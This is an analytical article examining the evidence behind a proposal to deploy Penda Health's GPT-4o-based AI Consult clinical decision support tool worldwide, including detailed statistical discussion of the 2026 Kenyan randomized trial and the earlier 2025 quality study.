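# The proposal to deploy the AI Consult clinical tool worldwide after the 2026 Kenyan trial

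## The AI Consult tool and the proposal to deploy it worldwide

AI Consult is a program that reads a clinician's notes during a patient's visit and warns of possible mistakes, leaving the decisions to the clinician. Software of this kind is called clinical decision support. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, developed AI Consult with the supplier of its record software. The advice comes from GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM) from the American company OpenAI. An LLM is trained on large amounts of text and generates text in reply to instructions. Researchers tested the tool in a randomized trial at Penda's 16 clinics from April to July 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2026. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but their patients did not do measurably better. A month after publication,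 one of the trial's senior authors said he was working to bring the tool to health systems around the world.

### The wording of the proposal

That author is Bilal Mateen, chief AI officer at PATH, a global health nonprofit based in Seattle. The proposal consists of two sentences in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story by Joseph Kim for the American radio network NPR. Kim writes that Mateen is "working toward implementing the tool globally" and "working toward bringing this tool to healthcare systems around the globe". Both sentences paraphrase Mateen, and neither includes a country, date, budget or software version. Kim quotes Mateen directly on a more modest claim, that he expects an "important incremental effect" from prompting clinicians with information.

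The trial paper does not propose deploying AI Consult worldwide. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) conclude that the tool did not reduce short-term treatment failure, that they found no safety concerns, and that larger studies are needed to learn whether it has a modest benefit. Treatment failure, their main outcome, means unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, or a safety event, including death, within 14 days. Anyone may ask Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, for a demonstration copy of the system, and full commercial use is open to negotiation, but the paper does not recommend that health ministries adopt it.

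In the University of Birmingham's press release from the day of publication, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the researchers more boldly describe the findings as having "global relevance", including for health systems in rich countries. The phrase is easy to overinterpret, because a trial that finds no significant benefit for patients is also relevant everywhere. Mateen's verdict in the release is "reassuring but also sobering", and Richard Riley, the Birmingham biostatistician and another senior author, cautions that whether the findings carry over to richer countries still needs to be evaluated.

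The trial's fifteen authors have issued no joint call for worldwide deployment. The closest statement predates the trial's results. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues report an earlier study of the tool across 39,849 visits and close with the hope that "systems like AI Consult will become the standard of care" worldwide. They leave validation in other health systems to future work. Eighteen people from Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County wrote that paper, and only three of them (Korom, Sarah Kiptinness and Najib Adan) are among the trial's authors. In OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the same eighteen people write of continuing to "study and scale these systems". Ambrose Agweyu, the trial's first author, appears to have made no public statement on scaling the tool.

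Two PATH publications from 2026 cover related subjects but do not mention AI Consult. In *From pilots to systems* (2026), Samuel Wambugu, who directs PATH's digital health centre for Africa, describes work to integrate AI-enabled decision support into primary care in Kenya, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, India and Nigeria, but names no product. In *When developing AI for health, scale needs rails*, published five weeks before the NPR story, Mateen (2026) discusses why health AI in Africa so often stalls after a successful pilot, and puts much of the blame on missing coding systems and on grants that end before any domestic budget takes over.

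Mateen had earlier set a fairly demanding test for such tools. When PATH (2025) announced the trial, he said that possible uses "must be backed by rigorous research" showing that both patients and health systems benefit. Speaking to GeekWire, he referred to "potentially very risky technology" and, on whether this tool would cut treatment failures, emergency admissions and deaths, said "I don't know the answer yet." He told Cortes, in *AI with Accountability*, that even an AI more accurate than a doctor "isn't enough to assume that it will benefit patients". By that test, the July 2026 plan is premature. Mateen told NPR that treatment failures are "just too rare in primary care" for a trial of this size to detect a difference. That may well be true, but the evidence he called for is still missing.

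Nicholas Okumu, the only sceptic in Kim's story, had been discussing the subject for months. He is an orthopaedic surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi who also works on health AI projects. In *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, Okumu (2026) warned against "premature celebration" of the earlier study's results. He thinks that AI, thoughtfully deployed, could help close the gap between the care Kenyan patients need and the care they get, but he told Kim that "even AI that's approved can still cause harm".

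### Clinical officers and paperless clinics

The proposal responds to an undisputed need. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers therefore deliver much of the primary care. After a three-year diploma and a year's supervised internship, they diagnose and treat patients without a physician present. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Kim that her team sometimes sees five or six patients an hour with widely varying complaints, often with no specialist to call on.

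More clinics alone would not solve this. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in low- and middle-income countries (those below the World Bank's high-income threshold), 60% of deaths from conditions that health care can treat occur among people who had already reached the health system. If that is right, much of the harm happens in the consulting room, where a second check of the notes might help.

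Penda is an unusually good place to try a clinical decision support tool. It has kept its records in a cloud-hosted system since 2017. In 2019 and 2020 it added decision trees that reminded clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90% within a year, while other quality programmes were also running. Most of Penda's competitors could not have done this. In *The Business Case* (2024), an interview published by IFC, the World Bank's private-sector arm, Korom says that very few outpatient providers in Kenya have electronic records, and that without going paperless "you can't implement clinical decision support even if you want to".

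Even at Penda, which had gone paperless, some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so AI Consult's advice arrived when the patient already had the medicine. Penda had to coach them to type their notes during the visit.

### One visit, step by step

Kim's story opens with a four-month-old boy who had a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri thought he had a cold. Then a yellow box appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She listened to it and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect. Njeri said the child "would have just gone home" without the alert. A specialist confirmed the defect and started him on medication, and he may need surgery.

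AI Consult runs the same way at every visit. The clinician types into the electronic medical record, the software in which the clinic keeps notes, orders and prescriptions. Five fields trigger the tool: the chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis and medications. When the clinician finishes one of these and moves to another, the software automatically sends the notes written so far to GPT-4o. The first version, in February 2024, had a button instead, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits.

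Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the model call right. Penda first considered calling the model when the patient moved to the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps, and it was uncomfortable to take them back.

The notes are sent without names, contact details or national identity numbers, but a clinician can still type a name into the free text. Penda trains its staff not to, and when its data team checked the notes for the 2025 study, it found possible identifiers in roughly 5 of every 10,000.

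The model receives the notes along with a prompt, a set of written instructions that is the same for every patient. The prompt sets out the model's role and limits, summarises Kenyan treatment guidelines, describes Penda's setting, and defines minor and critical problems. It also gives examples of green, yellow and red replies for the model to imitate. Much of Penda's tuning consisted of rewriting this prompt. Missing vital signs, for instance, trigger a red alert because they are needed to choose tests sensibly. Missing history details triggered so many red alerts in early testing that Penda loosened the rule. Another early version flagged children's notes that lacked a blood pressure reading, which Penda does not routinely take in children.

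The trial paper reports that the model ran at a temperature of 0.1. An LLM writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token a score z and picks one with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. A candidate scoring one point below the top one is a little under three times less likely to be picked at T = 1, but about 22,000 times less likely at T = 0.1, so the same notes should usually produce much the same advice. Top-p was set to 1.0, which means that the system did not exclude unlikely candidates altogether. Replies could be at most 1,024 tokens long, or several hundred words. The paper identifies the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the trial enrolled its first patients on 22 April, so either the earliest visits used another release or the date is wrong.

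The reply arrives in under three seconds on average, after Penda rewrote some of its code for speed. It always contains a colour, a reason for the colour, and an action for the clinician to consider.

| Signal | What the model has found | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A check mark |
| Yellow | A moderate or minor concern | A ringing bell, which the clinician may open or leave |
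| Red | A critical concern | A pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before going on |

The clinician can then accept the advice, copy parts of it into the notes, change it or ignore it. She does not have to act on a red alert, even after acknowledging it. If she alters the entry, the record system calls the model again and a new colour appears.

The infant's case shows how much of the work stays with the clinician. GPT-4o had the heart rate and notes that did not explain it, but no access to the murmur. Njeri had to measure and record the heart rate, take a yellow signal seriously, and then recognise what she heard through the stethoscope. The case illustrates well how the tool can help, but it is weak evidence of how often it does, because reporters who ask for a memorable case will be given one, and the visit took place months after the trial had ended.

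In a second example, from OpenAI, the record already contained all the information AI Consult needed. A patient's blood count showed a haemoglobin of 9.9 and unusually small red cells, which together point to anaemia, but the clinician had entered only a diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis. AI Consult pointed out the anaemia and suggested considering iron studies. The final record adds a diagnosis of iron deficiency anaemia but lists no iron studies, so the clinician seems to have accepted the warning without ordering the test.

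### The trial and the interests behind it

The Kenyan trial was cluster-randomized, which means that the researchers randomly assigned whole groups of patients instead of individual patients. Each group consisted of all the patients seen by one clinical officer. Of 103 clinical officers, 52 had AI Consult switched on and 51 had it switched off. The researchers chose this design because a clinician who used the tool for one patient could hardly avoid applying what they learned to the next.

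The trial found no significant difference in treatment failure with and without the tool (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds ratio is the odds with the tool divided by the odds without it, so a figure below 1 means fewer events with the tool. "Adjusted" means that the ratio accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials. This interval includes 1, the value for no effect.

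The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. PATH sponsored it, which means PATH was responsible for how it was run. Mateen, who proposes to deploy the tool worldwide, obtained the funding and works for PATH, which does much of its work introducing new health technologies. Korom and Kiptinness hold stock options in Penda Health, which would presumably gain if the system sold widely. The Gates Foundation also supports NPR's global health coverage, as the NPR story discloses, and NPR states that it alone is responsible for the content.

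OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance while Penda was developing AI Consult. According to the trial paper, Penda had chosen OpenAI's model before OpenAI offered help, and OpenAI had no part in the trial's design, data, analysis or write-up. However, OpenAI funded the 2025 study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis. This difference matters to anyone citing the two studies together as one body of evidence.

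None of this is a reason to distrust the trial's numbers. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the treatment failures without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Korom helped extract the data, but Paul Mwaniki, Lucinda Archer and Riley, who declare no competing interests, planned and carried out the statistical analysis. The main result also disappointed everyone with a stake in it. The competing interests matter more for the step from the trial to the proposal, which no blinded panel checked.

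### The case for deployment, reconstructed

Neither Mateen nor any co-author has set out a full argument for worldwide use. The six premises below are reconstructed from the two papers and from public statements by the people involved. A case for deployment seems to need all six.

1. **It helps.** Patients fare better when their clinicians have the tool, or clinicians at least make better decisions and patients can be expected to gain from that in time.
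2. **It is safe.** Bad advice is rare, and clinicians reject enough of it that the tool does not cause serious harm.
3. **It is cheap.** The trial's figure of 4 cents a patient covers the model alone, so the remaining costs must be bearable too.
4. **It can be kept running on a changing model.** OpenAI retires its older models, GPT-4o among them, and a successor has to do the job at least as well.
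5. **It will work elsewhere.** What held in a private urban network in Kenya will hold for other patients, staff, guidelines and languages.
6. **It can be supervised.** Somebody in each country will notice when the advice goes wrong, and will have the power to correct it or switch it off.

The argument is most persuasive when its first three premises are taken together. If a tool costs almost nothing and does no harm, even a small chance of a small benefit may justify using it, and waiting years for an enormous trial would delay any benefit. Many sensible clinical habits rest on this reasoning alone.

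The proposal depends on the second premise as much as the first, and the same trial has to support both. A study too small to detect a modest benefit is also too small to rule out a rare harm. An error too uncommon to detect among 9,691 patients might harm many people if the tool were used in the care of tens of millions. Agweyu and colleagues warn readers not to take the lack of observed differences as proof that care with the tool is equally safe.

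The fourth and fifth premises also raise the question of what "the tool" would be outside Nairobi. AI Consult has three parts: a record system that the vendor EasyClinic adapted for Penda, the prompt, and GPT-4o. A health ministry abroad would probably have its own record system, would need a prompt with its own guidelines, and would run a newer model. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that another general model could replace GPT-4o, and found they could adapt GPT-4o to Kenyan practice through the prompt, without retraining. Mateen told GeekWire that tools do not always need local tailoring, since high blood pressure readings point to hypertension wherever the patient lives.

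The trial researchers also suggest that clinics with lower standards than Penda's might gain more from the tool because they have more errors to catch. This is plausible, but such clinics are also the most likely to keep their notes on paper or write them up at the end of the day, and AI Consult can only check what a clinician has typed while the patient is still there.

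## Whether patients did better in the Kenyan trial

The first premise of the case for deployment is that the tool helps. The most direct evidence would be that patients recover more often when their clinician has AI Consult, but the Kenyan trial found no significant difference. Slightly more patients had a treatment failure with the tool than without it, yet the adjusted estimate is roughly a quarter fewer failures with the tool. Supporters and sceptics of the proposal can therefore each cite a figure from the same paper, and judging how much weight either figure deserves requires understanding where it comes from.

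### How the researchers counted failures

The researchers chose their main outcome before they had any data, so the results could not have influenced their choice. *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), PATH's plain-language summary of the protocol, gives the aim as reducing the number of patients who return with unresolved problems or need emergency care. It came out in March 2025, the month before enrolment began.

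Research assistants screened 17,626 patients at Penda's clinics. They excluded people who had come for routine visits, such as vaccinations and weight checks, and anyone who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral. The remaining patients were ill enough to see a clinician but not in immediate danger.

The 103 clinical officers knew which arm of the trial they were in, with the tool or without it. The patients did not, and neither did the research assistants who phoned them on days 3 and 14 to ask how they were. If a patient did not answer, the assistants called again every day. They lost track of only 90 patients, under 1%, which is excellent for telephone follow-up. Of these, 61 were in the arm with the tool and 29 in the arm without it, but the imbalance matters only if the missing patients did far worse than everyone else. At the usual failure rate of about 2%, the 32 extra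 missing patients would have added less than one failure.

The six family physicians then decided which reported events counted. Two of them independently read a summary of each event and judged whether it met the definition of treatment failure and whether it was related to the original complaint. If they could not agree, a third decided. The summaries did not show which trial arm the officer was in, and the physicians did not see the tool's advice during this review.

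The trial used a broad definition of failure, which included safety events such as missed diagnoses, inappropriate prescriptions and late referrals. The panel counted 196 failures, of which at most 31 involved a hospital admission or a death, so a typical failure was much milder.

The main analysis includes 9,347 patients. It leaves out 306 who had seen officers from both arms, and then another 254 who had seen more than one officer from the same arm. Agweyu and colleagues still call it an intention-to-treat analysis, which normally keeps all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to. Patients who need two clinicians may well be sicker than average. But the 254 were split almost evenly between the arms (130 and 124), and the 306 did not clearly belong to either arm, so the exclusions probably did not bias the result.

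### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

With the tool, 102 of 4,693 patients had a treatment failure (2.2%). Without it, 94 of 4,654 did (2.0%). The odds ratio calculated directly from these counts is 1.08, slightly worse with the tool. The adjusted odds ratio is 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08). (That 1.08 appears twice is a coincidence.)

There is a good reason for this adjustment, because the two arms' patients were spread differently across the 16 clinics, although any adjustment that turns a small apparent harm into a fair-sized apparent benefit deserves suspicion. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the patients in the tool's arm and 8.6% of those in the control arm. Pipeline treated 90 patients in the tool's arm and 585 in the control arm, while Kawangware treated 329 in the tool's arm and 24 in the control arm. For both arms to have the same spread, 38% of the patients in one of them would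 have had to be treated at a different clinic.

If clinics also differ in how often their patients fail treatment, because of poorer neighbourhoods, say, or sicker patients, the raw comparison mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of the clinic. An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go. In both clinics the tool cuts failures by exactly a quarter:

| Invented example | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
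|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (sicker patients) | 84 of 2,800 (3.0%) | 48 of 1,200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B (healthier patients) | 9 of 1,200 (0.75%) | 28 of 2,800 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 93 of 4,000 (2.3%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients attended clinic A. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The solution is to compare patients within the same clinic and then combine the comparisons. The trial's model does roughly this by giving each clinic and each officer a separate baseline risk and estimating the tool's effect on top of that.

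*Including random centre effects in design, analysis and presentation of multi-centre trials* gives the standard advice, which is to balance the random assignment within each centre where possible and otherwise adjust for the centre in the analysis. The trial's statistician randomly assigned officers in blocks of four, six or eight, and the trial's paper mentions no balancing by clinic. For the 2025 quality-improvement study, Penda had split the officers within each clinic. The arms still did not match perfectly, partly because officers move between clinics, but the gaps were much smaller than in the trial.

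The two odds ratios also differ in a subtler way. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* explains that an odds ratio comparing patients within a centre tends to lie further from 1 than one comparing patients across all centres, even when both are correct. The gap should be small when failures are as rare as 2%, and it cannot turn a harm into a benefit, so the reversal has to come from differences between clinics and between officers.

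Moving from 1.08 to 0.77 requires that patients in the tool's arm started with about 40% higher odds of failure because of where they went and whom they saw. If Zimmerman were the only unusual clinic, its failure rate would need to be between four and five times that of the others. If the excess were shared among all eight clinics where the tool's arm had the larger share of patients, their rate would need to be about 2.6 times that of the other eight. Those are large differences within one company in one city, but not absurd. Individual officers may account for part of the gap, since a single very busy officer has less influence on the model's result than on the raw totals.

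The paper reports how many patients each clinic contributed but not how many failures, so outsiders cannot yet check any of this. Agweyu and colleagues have promised that by June 2027, within a year of publication, they will deposit the data and code needed to replicate the results. The first thing to look for in that deposit would be a table of failures by clinic and arm.

The extended data include an estimated effect for each clinic, and 14 of the 16 estimates favour the tool. The pooled odds ratio is 0.76, with a 95% credible interval of 0.50 to 1.12, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The 14-to-2 split seems like strong support, because if the tool had no effect and each clinic were an independent test, a split at least that lopsided would occur less than once in 200 trials.

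However, the estimates for the 14 clinics mostly repeat the pooled result, because the model that produced them pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all 16, most strongly where a clinic has little data. The clinics averaged about 12 failures each. Kawangware had 24 control patients, among whom half a failure would be expected, so nearly all of its estimate comes from the other 15 clinics.

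Agweyu and colleagues also describe the variation between clinics as low. Their estimate, a standard deviation of 0.22 on the logarithmic scale, is fairly low, but its credible interval runs from 0.01 to 0.67. At the top of that range, the tool would help a great deal in some clinics and do harm in others. Each clinic had so few failures that the trial can hardly show whether the variation is low or that high.

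Also adjusting for patients' age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the officer's experience gives 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). The direction of the result is stable once the model accounts for the clinic, but all three adjusted figures are based on the same 196 failures, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence.

The adjusted estimate is the better of the two, and it is the source of a figure that has spread more widely than the paper. The NPR story on Michigan Public reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. That figure is 1 minus 0.77, a defensible summary of the adjusted result, but readers would naturally assume that fewer patients had treatment failures with the tool than without it, when eight more did.

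### The sample size and the figure of 139,000

The researchers sized the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, with 80% power, meaning that a real effect of that size would give a significant result four times out of five. The textbook formula for the number of patients needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 to the 80% power. For 2% and 1% this gives about 2,300 patients per arm.

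Patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results, so each adds less information than an independent patient would. To make up for this, the researchers multiplied the required number of patients by 1.5, a factor called the design effect. They also allowed for losing 10% of patients. The two adjustments bring the total to about 7,700, so the target of 9,000 left a margin.

The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so the number of patients needed rises quickly as the effect gets smaller. Detecting a 23% reduction, from 2% to 1.54%, requires about 12,900 patients per arm before the allowances and about 43,000 in total after them. With the follow-up the trial achieved, roughly 39,000 would be enough. A trial the size of the Kenyan one would detect a true 23% reduction only about three times in ten.

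The trial lacked precision because the researchers had planned for a very large effect, a halving of treatment failure. That was an ambitious hope for a tool that checks a clinician's notes, especially in a network that already audited its clinicians regularly. Agweyu and colleagues partly blame an event rate that was "lower than anticipated", but they had expected treatment to fail in 2% of control patients, and it failed in 2.0%. The trial recorded 196 failures in total, more than the roughly 140 expected if the tool had halved the failure rate.

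In NPR's story, Kim reports a much larger number, Mateen's estimate that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The estimate comes right after a quote from Mateen on how rare treatment failures are, so it seems to refer to treatment failure.

The 139,000 figure probably refers to hospital admissions and deaths. The trial paper's only comparable figure, more than 100,000 patients, appears in a passage about those events. According to the acknowledgements, PATH hired two independent academics, Jishnu Das and S. Watson, to calculate how much larger the trial would need to be to add a reduction in serious adverse events as a second main outcome. The University of Birmingham's press release also links "more than 100,000 patients" to hospitalisation and death. No published source explicitly links the 139,000 to an outcome, and arithmetic alone can't identify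 it. Using the trial's own allowances, a trial of 139,000 patients could detect a cut of about 30% in admissions and deaths or about 13% in treatment failure, and either might count as a meaningful difference.

The distinction matters because a conclusive trial sounds hopeless if it needs a sample of 139,000, but not if it needs 43,000. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, and the 2025 study covered almost 40,000 of them in eleven weeks.

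The number of clinical officers also limited the trial. The design effect equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per officer and ρ measures how alike one officer's patients are. A design effect of 1.5 with 90 patients per officer implies a ρ of about 0.0056. The design effect grows with m, so with this ρ, 103 officers cannot provide more information than about 18,000 independent patients would. Detecting a 23% reduction takes nearly 26,000, so on the researchers' own assumptions, no amount of extra time with the same officers would have been enough. At 90 patients each, the trial would have needed almost 480 officers, and Penda employs somewhat more than 100. A phased rollout, in which clinics switch the tool on at randomly chosen dates, would ease the problem because each officer would see patients both before and after the switch.

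The researchers considered extending the trial. They received the simulations on 25 July 2025, nine days after the last patient had enrolled, and after discussion with "relevant stakeholders" they decided against an extension because of the logistics and the cost. That seems reasonable given the numbers for admissions and deaths. But the paper reports no such calculation for a modest reduction in treatment failure, which would have been a more attainable target, though other clinic networks would have had to join.

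### "No benefit shown" and "a modest benefit not ruled out"

Both descriptions of the result are accurate, and each invites a mistake.

The trial did not show that AI Consult reduces treatment failure, but it did not rule out a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues come close to claiming there was none when they write in the abstract that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure". The interval for the odds ratio, 0.55 to 1.08, is compatible with a tool that has no effect and with one that prevents a third of failures. They estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. These figures come from a separate Bayesian model, so they do not quite match the odds ratio. At a failure rate of 2%, the odds ratio interval would mean from about nine fewer failures per 1,000 patients to between one and two more.

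The results come close to ruling out the effect the trial was designed to detect, a halving from 2% to 1%. That halving corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.49, which is just outside the main interval and even closer to the intervals from the other analyses, which start at 0.50. The absolute range still allows it, since a halving would mean 10 fewer per 1,000 and the range extends to 13 fewer. The paper's description of large effects as "unlikely" is therefore about right.

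"A modest benefit not ruled out" is weaker than it sounds, because a small enough trial can't rule out a modest benefit even from a treatment that doesn't work. If AI Consult had no effect, chance would still produce an adjusted odds ratio at least as far from 1 as the observed 0.77 in about one trial in eight. The data are about three times as likely if the true odds ratio is 0.77 as they are if it is 1. That is some evidence of a benefit, but the comparison is the most favorable one available, because 0.77 is the value that best fits the data. Someone who already thought a modest benefit likely can be a little more confident, but someone who doubted it has no strong reason to change their mind.

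The earlier study adds little evidence. Korom and colleagues report that 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool were not feeling better when Penda phoned about a week after the visit, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference is in the same direction but could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Penda reached fewer than 40% of the patients, and Korom and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Rates of unplanned return visits were nearly identical, at 6.0% and 6.2%.

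The trial might also have missed a real benefit, for several reasons. One is that follow-up lasted only 14 days. Without the alert, Njeri's infant patient with the heart murmur would have gone home with a diagnosis of a cold and probably recovered from it, so the visit might well have counted as a success two weeks later. Anaemia, high blood pressure and diabetes also do most of their damage much later. A benefit for conditions like these could hardly have shown up in the main outcome, and detecting it would take a longer study.

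Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, says in the press release that many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up with little treatment, so even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may barely change their outcomes. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool, so a perfect tool could have prevented at most about 20 treatment failures per 1,000 patients.

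The measure may sometimes count good care as a failure. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients given inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Patients who leave without the antibiotic they expected are perhaps more likely to come back or try another clinic. If a clinician drops an unnecessary prescription because of AI Consult and the patient returns with the same cough, the trial may count that as a failure. The physicians on the panel could filter out unrelated visits, but not return visits like this one. This probably had little effect on the result, since the trial found no change in how often feverish patients received antibiotics.

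The trial also had some contamination, meaning that the control group got some of the treatment. Officers from both arms worked in the same buildings and could talk to each other. A configuration error also briefly gave some control officers access to the tool, affecting 45 visits. Agweyu and colleagues mention both problems and correctly note that contamination tends to shrink the measured difference.

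Control officers' earlier use of AI Consult may have been a larger source of contamination, but the trial's paper does not discuss it. In the 2025 study, 57 of Penda's clinicians used the tool for eleven weeks. That study ended on 18 April 2025, and the trial enrolled its first patient in the same network four days later. If the trial's random draw was independent of the earlier one, about half of its control officers had just spent weeks with the tool. The paper does not report the actual number. Using the tool seems to have changed how clinicians worked, because the share of their visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35%. They were making fewer of the mistakes it flags, even before it responded. If those habits lasted, the trial compared officers who had the tool with a control group in which many had already learned from it.

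Casual talk between colleagues looks less important. Among clinicians without the tool, the share of visits with a red first response stayed between 45% and 50% throughout, although one clinician in the 2025 survey wrote that better notes had "a ripple effect" on these colleagues.

The trial's paper suggests that Penda's high standards may have left little to improve. The trial also added no incentives for clinicians to act on the tool's advice. In the 2025 study, clinicians began to resolve many more of their red alerts only after Penda started coaching them and showing them how they ranked among their peers. Officers in the trial used the tool as they would on any working day. This is the right test for a health ministry, although it is less favourable to the software.

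Any of these factors could have hidden a benefit, but none of them is evidence that there was one. They matter more to someone who has other reasons to expect the tool to help, such as the better notes and treatment plans the expert panel found.

### Satisfaction and visit length

Patients do not appear to have noticed the tool. Research assistants interviewed 826 of them on the day of the visit, 411 in the control arm and 415 in the intervention arm. The median satisfaction score was 4 out of 5 in both arms, and the adjusted odds ratio for high satisfaction was 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49). This is unsurprising, since the alerts appear only on the clinician's screen, but it is mildly reassuring, because a clinician who kept stopping to deal with pop-ups could easily have annoyed patients. When asked about the length of the consultation, 95% said it was "just right".

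The median consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes in both arms, and any time the tool added was under a minute. In the 2025 study, the median was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without. Visits in that study were longer mainly when the tool had run many times, which Korom and colleagues interpret as a sign that clinicians were spending the extra time on its advice.

Neither paper explains the gap. The two studies may have measured time differently, or officers may have become faster with practice. Or they may have given the alerts less attention once coaching was no longer part of the study, which would also be consistent with a smaller effect on patients. For a clinician who sees five or six patients an hour, as Njeri's team sometimes does, three extra minutes per patient would take up 15 to 18 minutes of the hour. A health system that coaches its staff to act on every alert should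 plan for the longer visits of the 2025 study rather than the trial's 11 minutes.

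## Whether clinicians' decisions improved

The trial could not determine whether patients did better with AI Consult, so the case for the tool relies heavily on process measures, which record what clinicians did or wrote rather than what happened to patients. Supporters argue that better decisions will eventually make patients healthier, even if 14 days of follow-up is too short to show it.

In the Michigan Public story, Mateen calls the idea "information-as-an-intervention". A health system would hand out timely advice rather like a vaccine, expecting it to do some good on average. Agweyu and colleagues are more guarded. They write that small gains in process "may ultimately translate into meaningful gains for patient outcomes" if established theories of how care improves are right. They cite Avedis Donabedian, a physician who in 1966 proposed judging medical care by its process as well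 as its results.

The argument works well for treatments already proved effective. Treating high blood pressure is known to prevent strokes, so if a tool led clinicians to treat more of it, that would be good evidence that the tool improves health, even if no patient had a stroke during the study. The argument is weaker for decisions in general, because the tool has to change what clinicians do as well as what they write, and the new decisions have to suit patients better than the old ones.

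### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

From 30 January 2025, Penda switched on AI Consult for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. After some departures, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues drew a random sample of 5,666 visits and sent the records, with names removed, to 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya. The physicians did not know that the visits came from a study of an AI tool. They scored history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

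The main results cover the seven weeks from 1 March, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool. Diagnostic errors were 16.0% less common with the tool (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and treatment errors 12.7% less common (6.8% to 18.3%). Korom and colleagues also calculate how many visits it took to avoid one error: 18.1 for diagnosis and 13.9 for treatment. Together, the two sets of figures imply these absolute rates:

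| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Relative fall, main period | Relative fall, first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

The falls for diagnosis and treatment barely changed when the researchers allowed for differences between clinics and patients and for each clinician having seen many patients.

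Physician raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool and in about half with it. Yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial, so most of what they counted as errors must have had no consequence that showed up within two weeks. Some would matter later, but others, such as a missing follow-up plan for a cold, might never.

A rough estimate of how much patients could gain assumes that every treatment failure came from a treatment error and that all such errors were equally dangerous. Cutting treatment errors by 13% would then cut failures by 13%, from 20 per 1,000 patients to between 17 and 18. The Kenyan trial was far too small to detect a reduction of that size. The gain would be larger if the tool mainly caught dangerous errors. It may have done so, since diagnostic errors fell by 31.5% in visits with at least one red alert about the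 diagnosis. The gain would be smaller if many failures had nothing to do with the clinician's decisions, which seems likely.

Two physicians who scored the same visit often disagreed. Their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error had a kappa of 0.22, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With errors in about half of the visits, this means they agreed in roughly 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Random disagreement of this sort tends to hide a difference between two groups, so it is no reason to doubt the fall.

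A bias that the raters shared would be more of a problem. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (typically 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 without it), and a physician may read a longer note as better care. History-taking errors fell most, and that category depends most on how much the clinician wrote. But the raters also found fewer incorrect main diagnoses and fewer inappropriate medicines, which length alone does not obviously explain. These two findings are the best evidence from Penda that some decisions changed.

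Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, complete the rating form. The models' ratings showed falls in treatment errors of 21.5% and 19.1%, both larger than the fall in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be due to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A clinician who edits her notes until one OpenAI model gives them a green rating will probably score well with another.

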